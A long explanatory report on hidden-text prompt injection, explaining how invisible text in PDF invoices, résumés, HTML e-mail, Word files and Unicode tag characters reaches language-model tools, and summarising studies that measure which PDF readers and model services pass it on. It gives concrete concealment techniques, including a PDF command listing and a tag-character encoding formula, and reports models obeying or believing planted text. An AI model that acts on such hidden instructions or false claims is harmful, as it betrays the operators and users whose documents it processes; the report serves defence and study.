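# Hidden-text injection: how invisible text in invoices and other documents can hijack AI tools

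## What a hidden instruction in a document is

Hidden-text injection is a way to manipulate software built on language models. Someone hides text in a document from human readers, but the software still extracts it and passes it to the model along with the visible text.

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice as a PDF. A clerk in accounts payable (the part of a business that checks and pays suppliers' bills) opens it and sees an ordinary bill with a logo, an invoice number, two lines for paper and toner, a total and a bank account. Just above the bottom margin is another sentence, which the clerk can't see because it is in white letters on the white page. The company's AI tool, which summarises incoming bills and fills in the payment record, receives that sentence as plain text, just like the total. Suppose the sentence is an instruction to end the summary with the word "marigold", and the tool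 follows it. Nobody has lost any money, but an outsider has changed what the company's software wrote by sending it a bill. The sender could just as easily have asked the tool to mark the invoice as approved.

The clerk and the tool get different versions because the file goes through two separate processes. Rendering turns it into the page that a person sees. Extraction recovers its text for other software to use, often from the PDF's text layer, which is the machine-readable text stored in the file. The colour of the letters makes no difference there. In *ResumeShield*, a study of AI tools that screen job applicants, Barach (2026) writes that an attacker's words must survive extraction and stay invisible to anyone who opens the document. White lettering is the best-known way to do both, but tiny type and text placed off the page can also work.

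### Why the model receives one stream of text

A language model is a program that takes some text, called the prompt, and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In the invoice tool, the operator, meaning the business that runs the tool, wrote the first part of the prompt, perhaps a request to list the supplier, the amount and the due date. The second part is the text of the invoice, which the supplier wrote. The document pipeline is the chain of software that receives the file, extracts its text, joins it to the operator's part, gives the combined prompt to the model and uses the result. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) shows the same layout for a hiring tool, where the untrusted text of a CV follows a trusted request for the candidate's strengths and weaknesses.

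A person could easily tell the company's request from the supplier's paperwork, but the model has no built-in way to do so. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no distinction between "data" and "instructions".

The comparison in that title is with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field, such as a username box, and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Developers can mark off the document's text with tags, and model makers can train their models to give the operator's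 instructions priority. David C regards such measures as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one, and expects them to reduce the risk without removing it.

Barach is more hopeful about marking. The paper writes the condition for an attack as

∃ t ⊆ candidate text : t ⊆ I

where I is the part of the prompt that carries the operator's instructions. In words: some piece of the outsider's text has ended up where the model looks for orders. A naive pipeline, which pastes the document straight after the operator's instructions, meets this condition every time. Barach's remedy is to fence off the document's text and declare everything inside the fence inert, and in the paper's benchmark that step alone stops every attack. The benchmark's "model", however, is a simulation that looks for commands only outside the fence, so the result follows from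 the set-up. A real model also processes what is inside the fence and may act on it.

### From white keywords to prompt injection

People were hiding words from readers while leaving them for machines long before language models. Early search engines ranked a web page partly by how often it used the words in a query, so sellers repeated them many times. Stanford NLP's *Spam*, a page from a 2008 textbook on information retrieval, describes how spammers responded when the repetition irritated visitors. They set the repeated words in the background colour, and the search engine still indexed them from the page's code. Google's spam policies still list white text on a white background as abuse, and now also cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results.

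Job applicants adopted the same trick. An undated column in ERE, a trade publication for recruiters, describes a human-resources director who thought her applicant database was broken because the same five people ranked highest whatever keywords she entered. When she pasted one résumé into Word and turned all the text black, hidden keywords appeared between the paragraphs.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, later searched 196,682 résumés from the hiring platform hireEZ for hidden content and found it in about 1 per cent. In the subset that goes back furthest, the rate was between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from late 2019 to 2023, when few employers could have been using language models to screen applicants. It rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported that applicants were reviving the "white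 font" hack against AI screening. By late 2025 it had fallen to 0.67 per cent.

A language model can follow instructions in the text it is given, whereas a keyword counter can only count hidden words. In September 2022 Riley Goodside demonstrated this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Goodside asked it to translate a text into French, but the text told the model to ignore the request and print a joke phrase. GPT-3 printed the phrase, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" (the phrase had appeared in a tweet that May) and traced the weakness to building prompts by joining strings of text. Willison at first hoped for a fix like the one for SQL injection, which puts instructions and data in separate slots. By April 2023 a note on the same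 post described this as "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the models then available.

Goodside's example is direct prompt injection, in which the person typing into the system is also the one trying to subvert it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the model will be given to read. The user is the victim in this case, and doesn't have to do anything unusual. The researchers tested this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page a user had open in the browser. They hid instructions in the page's code, where a visitor would never see them, and the instructions steered the chat, often for the rest of the session. Bing Chat blocked some requests when a user typed them but not when they came from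 a page.

At about the same time, the academic Mark Riedl tried a harmless version in public. According to Willison's account, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of prompt injections* (2023), Riedl added a note greeting Bing by name to a profile page, in white text on a white background. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) describes a later demonstration that used an office document. A researcher named Bargury hid 300 words of instructions for ChatGPT, in white size-one type, in a document that looked like a company's policy on meetings. The victim in the demonstration only asked for a summary of a recent meeting.

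By July 2026 the technique had appeared in a court filing. Search Engine Journal reports that a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut scattered three-point white text through a motion, asking any AI model that processed the motion to agree with it. The court noticed the odd white space and sanctioned him.

### Commands and false facts

Hidden text can inject either a command or a false fact. The white sentence on the invoice might be an instruction to the tool to record the bill as approved, or a statement that the finance director approved it on 3 March. The false statement works if the model treats it as one more piece of information about the bill.

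Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, illustrates the difference with two messages meant for an AI agent, a language model that can act through tools, that is shopping for airline tickets. Both offer a ticket for £100. One also tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other promises to refund 90 per cent of the price after three days. The second message contains no instruction, but if the promise is false, the agent may still buy the ticket. Schlichtkrull argues that software trained to spot commands will not detect it. A false claim generally looks like a true one, so telling them apart requires checking against something outside the document.

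In the résumés, false facts are far more common than commands. Zhang and colleagues classed 90.5 per cent of the hidden passages in one dataset and 95.7 per cent in the other as "data injection", meaning lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. They suspect that this is partly because hiring software sorts a résumé into fields before scoring it, so a stray command gets lost while a false skill ends up in the skills field and counts towards the score. Invoice tools also sort text into fields, such as the supplier, the amount and the account to pay, so the same reasoning should apply to them. The percentages may not, because many of the applicants were probably targeting older keyword-matching software rather than language models.

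An invoice that openly demands too much money is ordinary fraud rather than hidden-text injection, and the clerk has at least a chance of spotting it. Barach likewise excludes visible false claims from the study, treating them as a problem of truthfulness. Not all hidden text is an attack. Google's policies allow text meant only for the screen readers that blind people use, and Zhang and colleagues found that watermark fragments from file converters could set off their detector.

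### The four conditions

A white sentence in a PDF does nothing by itself. For it to cause harm, such as a payment that should not have gone out, four conditions must all hold:

1. The pipeline extracts the hidden text and gives it to the model.
2. The model obeys it or believes it, which is shorthand for saying that the output follows the command or treats the false fact as true.
3. Something acts on that output, whether a person or a program.
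4. No check stops the result.

As a chain of probabilities for one document:

**P(harm) = P(extracted) × P(obeyed or believed, if extracted) × P(acted on, if obeyed or believed) × P(not caught, if acted on)**

Each factor after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the multiplication is exact even when the steps influence one another, as when a well-worded sentence misleads both the model and the clerk who reads its summary. The product can never be larger than its smallest factor, so the risk is zero if any factor is zero.

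Each factor depends on a different part of the system. The first depends on the file and the software that extracts its text. Thomson Reuters says that its legal assistant CoCounsel runs Word and PDF documents through optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from an image of the page, and that white-on-white text therefore never reaches the model. If the company is right, it hardly matters for this trick how easily the model can be fooled.

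The second factor depends on the model and on how the operator has written and laid out the prompt. The third depends on what the operator has connected to the output. A tool that only writes summaries can mislead a clerk, who may then pay the bill, but an agent with access to the payment record can change it without anyone watching. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. The fourth factor depends mostly on the business's routines, such as whether someone compares the invoice with the purchase order or phones the supplier when a bank account changes.

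Studies of hidden text measure different parts of this chain, so their percentages are easy to misread. Zhang and colleagues counted résumés that contained hidden text but did not test whether it changed any screening result, so their 1 per cent shows only how often applicants try it. Barach's benchmark compares each doctored résumé with a clean copy and counts an attack as successful only if the screening model obeyed the hidden command, raised the score by more than 10 points out of 100, or moved the candidate up to the top verdict. That covers the first two factors but not whether an employer interviews or hires anyone. Readers also cannot safely multiply a figure from one company's extraction software by a figure from another company's model, because the second factor has to describe the same pipeline and the same hidden sentence as the first.

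## How a page can carry text that people cannot see

Whether a pipeline extracts text that nobody can see depends first on how the file stores its words. A PDF invoice exported from accounting software is largely a list of drawing commands that choose a font, move to a point on the page, and paint some characters. A viewer such as Adobe Acrobat carries out these commands to produce the page that the clerk reads. Extraction software goes through the same list, but instead of painting the characters, it looks up which letters they stand for.

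### Two paths through the same file

A drawing command stores each character as a number, called a character code. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines a glyph as the visible shape of a character, and a font as a file that holds glyphs and links codes to them. With an ordinary font, a viewer that reads code 82 looks up the glyph for that code and draws an R.

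Extraction has to produce letters instead of shapes, so it uses Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters in the world's main writing systems. The PDF standard, ISO 32000, sets the rules in a clause headed *Extraction of Text Content*, which distinguishes the "information content" of text from its "rendered appearance". The software first looks for a ToUnicode table, an optional list that gives the Unicode character for each code in a font. If there is none, it can use the font's encoding and glyph names, so that a glyph named "Adieresis" becomes Ä. If that fails too, the standard lets the software choose a character.

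None of these lookups uses the shape that the viewer draws. Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that ISO 32000 does not require the page and the extracted text to agree. They don't regard this as a defect. The separate route exists so that people can search a PDF, copy from it and have it read aloud, and the standard was written before anyone fed PDFs to language models. As a result, a model can receive words that differ from the ones on the page, even when every program follows the rules.

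### One white word, command by command

The commands below paint one line of an invoice in black and a harmless marker word in white. PDF software ignores everything after a percent sign, so the notes on the right are only for human readers.

```
BT                                 % begin text
/F1 11 Tf                          % use font F1 at 11 points
0 0 0 rg                           % set the colour to black
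72 500 Td                          % move to the middle of the page
(Toner, 4 cartridges   212.00) Tj  % paint this line
1 1 1 rg                           % set the colour to white
0 -460 Td                          % move down to the bottom margin
(marigold) Tj                      % paint this word
ET                                 % end text
```

The three numbers before `rg` are the amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 1. The numbers before `Td` are distances in points (72 to an inch).

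| On the page | In the extracted text |
|---|---|
| Toner, 4 cartridges 212.00 | Toner, 4 cartridges 212.00 |
| (blank) | marigold |

The viewer draws the word "marigold" in white on a white background. A suspicious clerk could find it by dragging the mouse across the bottom margin, then copying the selection into a text editor.

White text needs only one unusual setting. *Invisible Ink* (Wermelinger, 2025), a set of slides for the PDF Association, gives examples of zero-size and fully transparent text that are just as short.

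### The ways to hide text in a PDF

Liu and Ming searched systematically for such mismatches. They used a machine-readable version of the PDF rules to generate 532 groups of test files, each group varying a feature that might affect the page or its text, and ran the files through several open-source PDF programs. The programs disagreed with one another on 154 groups, and on 72 of those they disagreed about the text. After merging cases with the same cause, the researchers had 25 mechanisms that reliably make the extracted text differ from the page. Eleven of these hide text, while the other fourteen leave every word visible but change what the software extracts.

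Several of the eleven methods display the text in a form that people cannot read. The most common, according to *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), is to match the letters to their background, and it works as well with black on black as with white on white. Type can also be so small that it looks like a speck or a thin line. Liu and Ming list letters squeezed to almost no width, letters flattened to no height, and letters with their opacity set to zero.

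A PDF can also contain text that the viewer never paints. Each piece of text has a rendering mode, which normally makes the viewer fill in the letters or draw their outlines. In mode 3, the viewer does neither. In mode 7, it uses the letters only as a stencil that limits where later drawing can appear. In both cases the characters stay in the page's list of drawing commands, where extraction software can pick them up.

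A designer can group parts of a page into a layer, which the PDF standard calls optional content, and hide them all by switching the layer off. Some extraction tools skip a layer that is off, while others return its text.

Text can also be placed outside the visible area of a page. Murray describes two boundaries of a PDF page: the MediaBox, which is the full sheet, and the CropBox, which is the part that a viewer displays. Text outside the CropBox is hidden but remains in the file. A clipping path can also hide text within the page by limiting the visible drawing to a chosen area.

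An even simpler method is to cover the text. A viewer draws the page in the order of the commands, so a logo or white rectangle drawn later can cover a sentence drawn earlier. Careless redaction fails because a black bar drawn over a name leaves the name in the file. This is why the standard, as Wermelinger notes, requires redaction software to remove the content itself.

Some text in a PDF is not part of the page. The metadata includes a title, author, subject and keywords, and the file can also carry sticky-note comments, bookmarks and attached files. A clerk could open most of these but rarely has a reason to. This text reaches the model only if the pipeline collects it, so a tool that reads just the page's commands will miss the keywords. Liu and Ming leave metadata out of their catalogue because it involves no conflict between the page and its text.

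### E-mail and Word files

Many suppliers put the details of a bill in the e-mail itself, and most business e-mail is written in HTML, the language of web pages. A mail program displays the HTML as a formatted message, and the sender's style settings control what appears. Murray lists settings that hide a passage by removing it from the layout, leaving its space blank, making it fully transparent, or placing it thousands of pixels to the left of the screen.

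HTML can also contain comments, which are notes in the code that the mail program does not display. Software that converts a message to plain text before passing it to a model usually discards the comments, while software that passes on the raw code keeps them. *When Skills Lie* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines the second case in "skills", which are files of instructions that people install for AI agents. A person who checks the formatted view of a skill does not see the comments, but the agent receives them with the rest of the source.

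Microsoft Word has a character format called Hidden, in the same dialog box as bold and italic. Hidden text normally doesn't appear on screen or in print, though a reader can reveal it by turning on formatting marks. The words remain in the file, as do comments and deletions that Word is still tracking. White lettering also works in Word. If the pipeline converts the document to PDF before reading it, Word normally leaves out text in the Hidden format, as it does when printing, but white letters go through as ordinary text.

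### Invisible Unicode characters

All these methods depend on formatting, but Unicode also contains invisible characters that work even in plain text. The best known are the tag characters, a block of 128 code points that largely mirrors ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Microsoft (2026) explains that the block was meant for marking a text's language and is now largely deprecated. Most fonts and programs don't display these characters.

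The conversion is a single addition:

**tag character = ASCII code + 0xE0000**

The "0x" marks a number as hexadecimal, or base 16, which Unicode uses for its code numbers. The letter m is 0x6D, and its invisible counterpart is 0xE006D. The word "marigold" becomes eight invisible characters, which could sit inside the word "Toner" on an invoice without moving any of the visible letters. Anyone who copied the line would usually copy the hidden characters too.

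*Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), a study of how models respond to invisible characters, also tested an older code that spells out each letter as eight binary digits, using one zero-width character for 0 and another for 1. "Marigold" would take 64 characters instead of eight. A model would have to work out the binary code before it could read the word, whereas a tag character differs from its letter only by a fixed amount.

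Many other Unicode characters may also be invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 control and formatting characters, of which 130 had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a spreadsheet file. The researchers caution that a character invisible in one program can leave a gap or a symbol in another, so the sender cannot be sure what the recipient will see.

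Spammers also use tag characters to get past filters, so finding one in a message does not show that the message contains instructions for a model. Microsoft's search for these characters in e-mail flagged roughly 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Nearly all the new messages offered business finance, and their senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters would miss them. Microsoft examined a sample and found no hidden instructions.

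### When every word is visible

Fourteen of Liu and Ming's mechanisms need no extra passage. The clerk can see all the words on the page, but the extracted text is different. A doctored font can do this. In TrueType, a common font format, the viewer finds the glyph for a character by adding an offset to its code:

**glyph number = offset + character code**

In an example from Xiong and colleagues, the letter "a" has code 97 and an offset of 100, which add up to glyph number 197. The digit "3" has code 51. If someone changes its offset to 146, the sum is also 197, and every stored "3" looks like an "a". By changing the offsets of enough characters, an attacker can make a stored sentence appear on the page as a different one.

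Editing the ToUnicode table has the opposite effect, changing the extracted text but not the visible page. In Liu and Ming's example, code 82 still paints an R, but the table now maps it to the Unicode character A. The change affects every R in that font, so this is a clumsy way to alter a single figure on a bill.

Replacement text is a more precise method. A PDF can attach a string called ActualText to any stretch of the page to state what that stretch means. In an example from Liu and Ming, a viewer displays the word "SAFE", but software that uses the replacement text extracts "FRAUD". Not all extraction software uses it, but with software that does, a total that appears on the page as 212.00 could reach the model as 2,120.00.

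The order in which a PDF stores text can also change its meaning. The file's commands can place pieces of text anywhere and in any sequence, and Wermelinger points out that letters stored as "parrot" can appear on the page as "raptor". Building a longer message this way is awkward, because it can use only the letters on the page, and the unused ones come out as gibberish. Tables raise a more practical problem. Suppose an invoice has labels on the left and amounts on the right, but the file stores all the labels first. A person reads across each row, while a simple extraction tool returns all the labels followed by all the amounts, and the model has to infer which amount belongs to which label.

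The remaining mechanisms exploit fonts with missing or misleading information. Viewers can often still draw the page, partly because they have had to handle faulty fonts for decades. Adobe's *PDF Reference* (2001) already mentioned workarounds for popular fonts with incorrect encoding information. Extraction software has to infer the characters, and different programs do this differently. In one of Liu and Ming's test files, the page shows "ABC", but a program that relies on glyph names returns "CAB". In another, some programs read plain English letters in pairs and return Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. An attacker has less control over such results, so they seem better suited to garbling a figure than to planting an instruction.

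Liu and Ming define these failures by comparing two sets of claims. V(D) is the set a person can learn from the visible document D, and Xₑ(D) is the set contained in the text that extraction tool e produces. The extraction is sound if Xₑ(D) has no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it. It is complete if it leaves out nothing from V(D) that would change the result of the task. A white sentence that falsely reports the finance director's approval makes the extraction unsound but not incomplete, because the rest of the invoice still reaches the model. Replacing 212.00 with 2,120.00 in the extracted text makes it both unsound and incomplete, because the true total is lost. A filter that deletes hidden passages would not fix the changed total, because there is no hidden passage to delete.

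A forger could make such a file from an existing PDF. Liu and Ming added fourteen of the mechanisms (the eleven that hide text and the three that use ToUnicode or ActualText) to an existing PDF without changing how its first page looked. For each mechanism, at least one of six extraction tools returned the planted text.

### Ordinary uses of the same features

Many honest invoices contain invisible text, so the simplest defence, rejecting any file that has it, would block them too. Scanning a paper bill produces a photograph with no text layer. Scanning software often runs OCR on the photograph and places the recognised words over it in mode 3, so people can search and copy them. On a software forum, a user called MaxMotovilov described such files in *Does PDF Creator 1.5 support invisible text (3 Tr)?*. Adobe Reader showed only the scanned pages and let the user select the invisible words,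 but another program displayed the words on top of the scans. Wermelinger calls invisible content in PDFs "omnipresent", citing these scans along with metadata and accessibility features.

Replacement text also has everyday uses. The PDF Association's *Glossary of accessibility terminology in PDF* lists pictures that represent words, corrections to OCR errors, and text whose font lacks a proper Unicode mapping. A copy of Adobe's documentation in VeryPDF's *Document Interchange* adds the decorated capitals of illuminated manuscripts. ToUnicode tables help with ligatures, which are single glyphs that stand for several letters. Many fonts draw the "ffl" in "waffle" as one glyph, and without a table that maps it back to three letters, a search for the word could fail.

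Fonts with missing tables are also common, especially in academic papers. Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that flags suspicious fonts. They examined 30 of its high-confidence findings from a collection of public PDFs, and all 30 were harmless. Most came from TeX, the typesetting system that many scientists use.

Companies often hide a line of HTML at the top of an e-mail so that it appears as the preview in the recipient's inbox. Microsoft Outlook also reads some HTML comments as formatting instructions, which lets a sender include content that only Outlook displays. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) excluded 134,686 messages, about a tenth of those remaining at that stage, because such comments might make them look different in different mail programs. Word applies its Hidden format to the entries it uses to build an index.

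Tag characters are the easiest to do without. Their one routine use is in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, each of which consists of a black flag followed by invisible letters for the region. Microsoft's first attempt at a detector repeatedly gave false alarms on these three emojis. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* recommends removing tag characters before text reaches a model. It acknowledges that the three flags may then turn plain black, which would matter little to an accounts payable department.

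Some people hide instructions for a model without meaning harm. Murray found a research paper with a hidden request that any AI reviewer include a particular phrase in its review, so that the authors could tell if a reviewer had delegated the review to a chatbot. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) applies a similar idea to teaching by placing tag characters in an assignment that a student might paste into a chatbot.

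Liu and Ming therefore want the pipeline to decide which differences between the page and the extracted text are legitimate and to block the rest. On a scanned invoice, an invisible layer that repeats the words in the picture is normal, but one that contains an extra sentence about payment needs an explanation.

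## Which document readers pass hidden text to the model

The way a document pipeline reads an invoice determines whether a company's AI tool receives the word "marigold" hidden in white text at the bottom. The pipeline can extract the file's text layer, render the page as an image and read that, or give the model both.

### Text, image or both

Extracting the text layer usually takes the least computing. *IntraGuard* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes how chatbots that accept PDFs typically do it. A parsing library such as PyMuPDF extracts the text and puts it in reading order. Other software then cuts off the end of overlong documents, removes repeated headers and watermarks, and splits the rest into chunks of a few paragraphs. When the user asks a question, the chatbot passes the best-matching chunks to the model. White text normally survives extraction, but it can be lost later if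 it sits at the end of a very long document or in a chunk that has little to do with the question, which is unlikely in a one-page invoice.

In the second method, the pipeline renders the page as an image, then runs OCR on it or gives it to a model that can process images. White text does not show up in the image.

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, compared the two methods on a small scale. Keuper put a sentence above the title of a conference paper in black type, in white type and in type too small to notice. To see which readers picked it up, Keuper looked at the text the parsing tools extracted and asked the models in the web chats a question about the document.

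| Reader | Black text | White text | Tiny text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT web chat | yes | yes | yes |
| PyMuPDF | yes | yes | yes |
| Mistral OCR, given the PDF | yes | yes | yes |
| Mistral OCR, given an image of the page | yes | no | no |
| Gemini web chat | yes | no | no |

In Keuper's table, Mistral OCR returned the white sentence when given the PDF but not when given a picture of the same page. A product with "OCR" in its name may therefore still take text from the file. When a vendor says that documents go through OCR, as Thomson Reuters does about CoCounsel, a buyer should ask whether the software converts every page to an image first. The table has a single yes or no for each case and dates from 2025, so it is better evidence about the two methods than about the current products.

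Models lose accuracy when they read only the image of a page. *Found but Not Read* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about page images, reports that they often miss evidence on pages they already have. Adding text from OCR raised accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points, and adding an exact text layer roughly doubled that gain. The extra text did not help with charts and figures, but most of an invoice is text.

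This helps to explain why the large AI companies use the third method. Their customers' software usually sends requests to a model through an API (application programming interface). According to OpenAI's *File inputs* guide, the API extracts the text and page images from a PDF and sends both to the model. Google's *Document understanding* describes the same process for Gemini 3 and adds that the extracted text is free. Anthropic's guide, whose examples use the recent model Claude Opus 5.5, says each page is converted to an image and supplied with its text.

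This method passes the white word to the model with the rest of the text. The model also gets a picture of the page in which the word isn't visible, so in principle it could notice that the two don't match.

Rendering a page as an image doesn't remove visible text. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which words inside images misled models or gave instructions to AI assistants. The image would still include a sentence in an invoice's small print that a clerk could read but doesn't.

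### Sixteen PDF tools

Liu and Ming tested far more readers, 16 in all. For each of their 25 mechanisms for making the extracted text differ from the page, they built a one-page PDF containing a meaningless marker and ran it through every reader. Ten of the readers, including Adobe Acrobat, Foxit and several open-source libraries, can both display a page and extract its text. The other six produce text for later software, such as a language model, to use.

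For the first ten tools, the researchers compared the page each tool rendered with the text it extracted. They inspected every rendered page by eye and counted a mismatch only if the page looked innocent but the extracted text contained the marker or some other predicted wrong text. For the other six, they checked only whether the tool extracted the wrong text.

Every mechanism worked on at least one tool, and every tool failed on some mechanisms. Of the ten tools, Acrobat had the fewest mismatches, 9 of 25, and PDFium had the most, 22. Acrobat's count slightly understates its failures, because it exported no text from several of the files with faulty fonts and the researchers did not count that as a mismatch. The six text tools ranged from 10 mismatches for LlamaParse, which is designed for AI applications, to 20 for PyPDF, a common open-source library.

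Nine of the ten display tools and all six text tools extracted white text. All ten display tools extracted tiny text, but only four of the text tools did. Only three display tools returned text placed off the page, as did at least three of the text tools (PyPDF, PDFMiner and OpenDataLoader). Off-page text is probably easier to filter because extraction software already tracks where text sits in order to sort it into lines, whereas checking colour requires determining what is behind the letters.

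OpenDataLoader advertises a filter for hidden text. In the version tested, the filter removed tiny text, text flattened to zero height and text in switched-off layers, but it let through white, transparent and off-page text.

The choice of tool can also change how hidden text reaches the model. In one test file, the page shows the code "LARK-27", followed by a hidden "XQ9" in zero-height letters. Liu and Ming opened it with seven PDF loaders available in LangChain, a popular kit for building applications on language models. PyPDF returned "LARK-27XQ9", Docling "XQ9LARK-27", Unstructured "LARK-27X" and OpenDataLoader "LARK-27". If the code were the reference number on a bill, four companies using LangChain with different loaders could record four different numbers.

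### Seven commercial services

A marker in the extracted text shows only that the first of the four conditions holds. Liu and Ming tested whether hidden text affects what a model writes by sending a second set of documents to seven commercial services through their official APIs. They used each company's most capable model that accepted PDFs in March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.

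The planted text consisted of harmless false claims, with no instructions to the model. In some documents it was a whole paragraph added to a short news story, such as one about a library reopening after repairs. The researchers asked for a summary of two or three sentences and checked whether it included the false claim. In other documents the planted text changed a short answer, for example from "LARK-27" to "LARK-27XQ9", and the researchers asked a question with that answer. Eleven of the mechanisms were tested in both kinds of document, for a total of 36 tests per service.

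They ran each test ten times. A service counted as exposed to a mechanism if the model repeated the planted text at least once. They read every summary in which the injection appeared to succeed and excluded those in which the model only warned about hidden text.

All seven services were exposed to hidden text, from Gemini 3 with 12 of the 25 mechanisms to GPT-5.4 with 21. Counting one success in ten as exposure is lenient, but a stricter standard would change little. In the summary tests, 65 of the 69 exposed combinations of mechanism and service succeeded at least eight times out of ten, as did 96 of 100 in the question tests.

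Ten trials still give only a rough estimate of how often an attack would work. If all n trials succeed, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval that Liu and Ming used is

**n ÷ (n + 1.96²) = 10 ÷ 13.84 ≈ 72 per cent**

so even a perfect score is compatible with a failure in every four or so attempts.

A model might also have produced some of the false claims by chance. To check, the researchers removed the planted mechanism from all 36 documents, left the visible page and the request unchanged, and ran each document five times on each of the seven services. None of those 1,260 runs produced a false claim or answer, so the planted text almost certainly caused the ones in the runs that included it.

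The study gives less detail about white text on individual services than about the PDF tools. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, were exposed to all eleven methods of hiding text, which include white, tiny and off-page text. Gemini 3 was exposed to ten. Kimi K2.6, from another Chinese company, Moonshot, was exposed to seven, apparently because its software removes some hidden passages. That filtering worked mainly on separate paragraphs, and most hidden text got through when it was a few characters attached to a visible line. On an invoice, the software might therefore remove a hidden paragraph but miss three hidden characters added to an account number.

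The results also suggest that giving a model both the page image and the text is a weak defence. Gemini 3 receives both, according to Google's guide, yet it repeated claims that did not appear in the image.

The planted text contained false claims but no commands, so the counts show only how often a service extracted a claim and the model treated it as true. A service that passes on white text will also pass on a command written in white, but the model may respond to the command differently.

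### Why the reading software matters more than the model

Liu and Ming found mostly zeros and near-perfect scores. Middling scores, such as four or six out of ten, would likely be common if the result depended mainly on whether the model treated the planted text as true. They therefore conclude that it depends mainly on an earlier step, when the reading software either includes the text or leaves it out.

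Stronger evidence comes from sending documents to the same model by different routes. A business can often use a model through its maker's API, a cloud company that hosts it, or the maker's web chat. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 mechanisms through OpenAI's API but only 17 through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. White text still worked through Azure, but off-page text, tiny text, letters flattened to zero height, and one file with its columns stored in a misleading order did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was exposed to 15 mechanisms through each of Anthropic's API and Amazon's cloud service.

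Web chat made more of a difference, though not always in the same direction.

| Model | Exposed through the API (of 25) | Exposed through web chat (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen (two different models) | 17 | 13 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |

If a clerk tests a doctored invoice in a web chat and the hidden text doesn't affect the summary, the clerk still learns little about how the company's own invoice tool would handle it, because that tool probably uses an API.

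Changing the model but keeping the same company's reading software often had no effect. Three Anthropic models of different sizes and abilities (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) were exposed to the same 15 mechanisms. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 were each exposed to 21, and GPT-5.5 to 18, because off-page text, tiny text and flattened letters no longer worked. Those three were among the four that had failed through Azure, which suggests that the two companies had separately added similar filters. White text still got through both companies' software.

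Outsiders cannot see inside these services, and a web chat may differ from an API in other ways, such as the instructions its maker gives the model. Programs that run a model on the user's own computer allow a more direct check. Liu and Ming examined the prompts that two such programs, Ollama and LM Studio, prepared for the model. Ollama's prompt contained the planted text for 16 of the mechanisms, and LM Studio's for 17. Running a model locally keeps an invoice away from cloud companies but doesn't remove hidden text from it.

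Organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in the PDFs of submitted papers to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that most models followed the instructions in over 80 per cent of trials, and suggest that the remaining differences between models may partly reflect how each one reads a PDF.

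### The 120-page result

Gemini's web chat looks like the safest option in the table. It resisted all 25 mechanisms, and Keuper had earlier found that it missed white and tiny text. Both results are consistent with the service rendering the page and reading the image.

Liu and Ming then added harmless filler pages, keeping the planted text on the last page. At 40 and 80 pages, the web chat still resisted all 25 methods. At 120 pages, it was exposed to 21 of them: all eleven that hide text, all three that rewrite visible words through a font table or replacement text, six of the eight that depend on faulty fonts, and one of the three that change the reading order.

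The obvious explanation is that Gemini reads images of short documents and switches to the text layer for long ones. Liu and Ming suggest it does this to save computing, since each extra page must be rendered and read as an image. On their machine, rendering an academic paper and running OCR on it took more than 20 seconds on average. They did not find the exact length at which Gemini switches, and users get no sign of the switch.

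*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested the web chats of Claude, GPT and Gemini by uploading files and asking the models how the documents appeared to them. Gemini described a record with extracts of text from the front and back of the file, even for a PDF, which suggests that the service doesn't rely on images alone. Models can be wrong about their own input, though, so this is weaker evidence than Liu and Ming's tests.

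Few invoices run to 120 pages. A bill for a building project, with months of timesheets and delivery notes attached, could.

### Word files

Suppliers also send bills and supporting documents in Word, where the third method is often unavailable. OpenAI's API extracts only text from Word files, and Google's treats everything other than PDF as plain text, so the model gets no image of the page to compare with the text.

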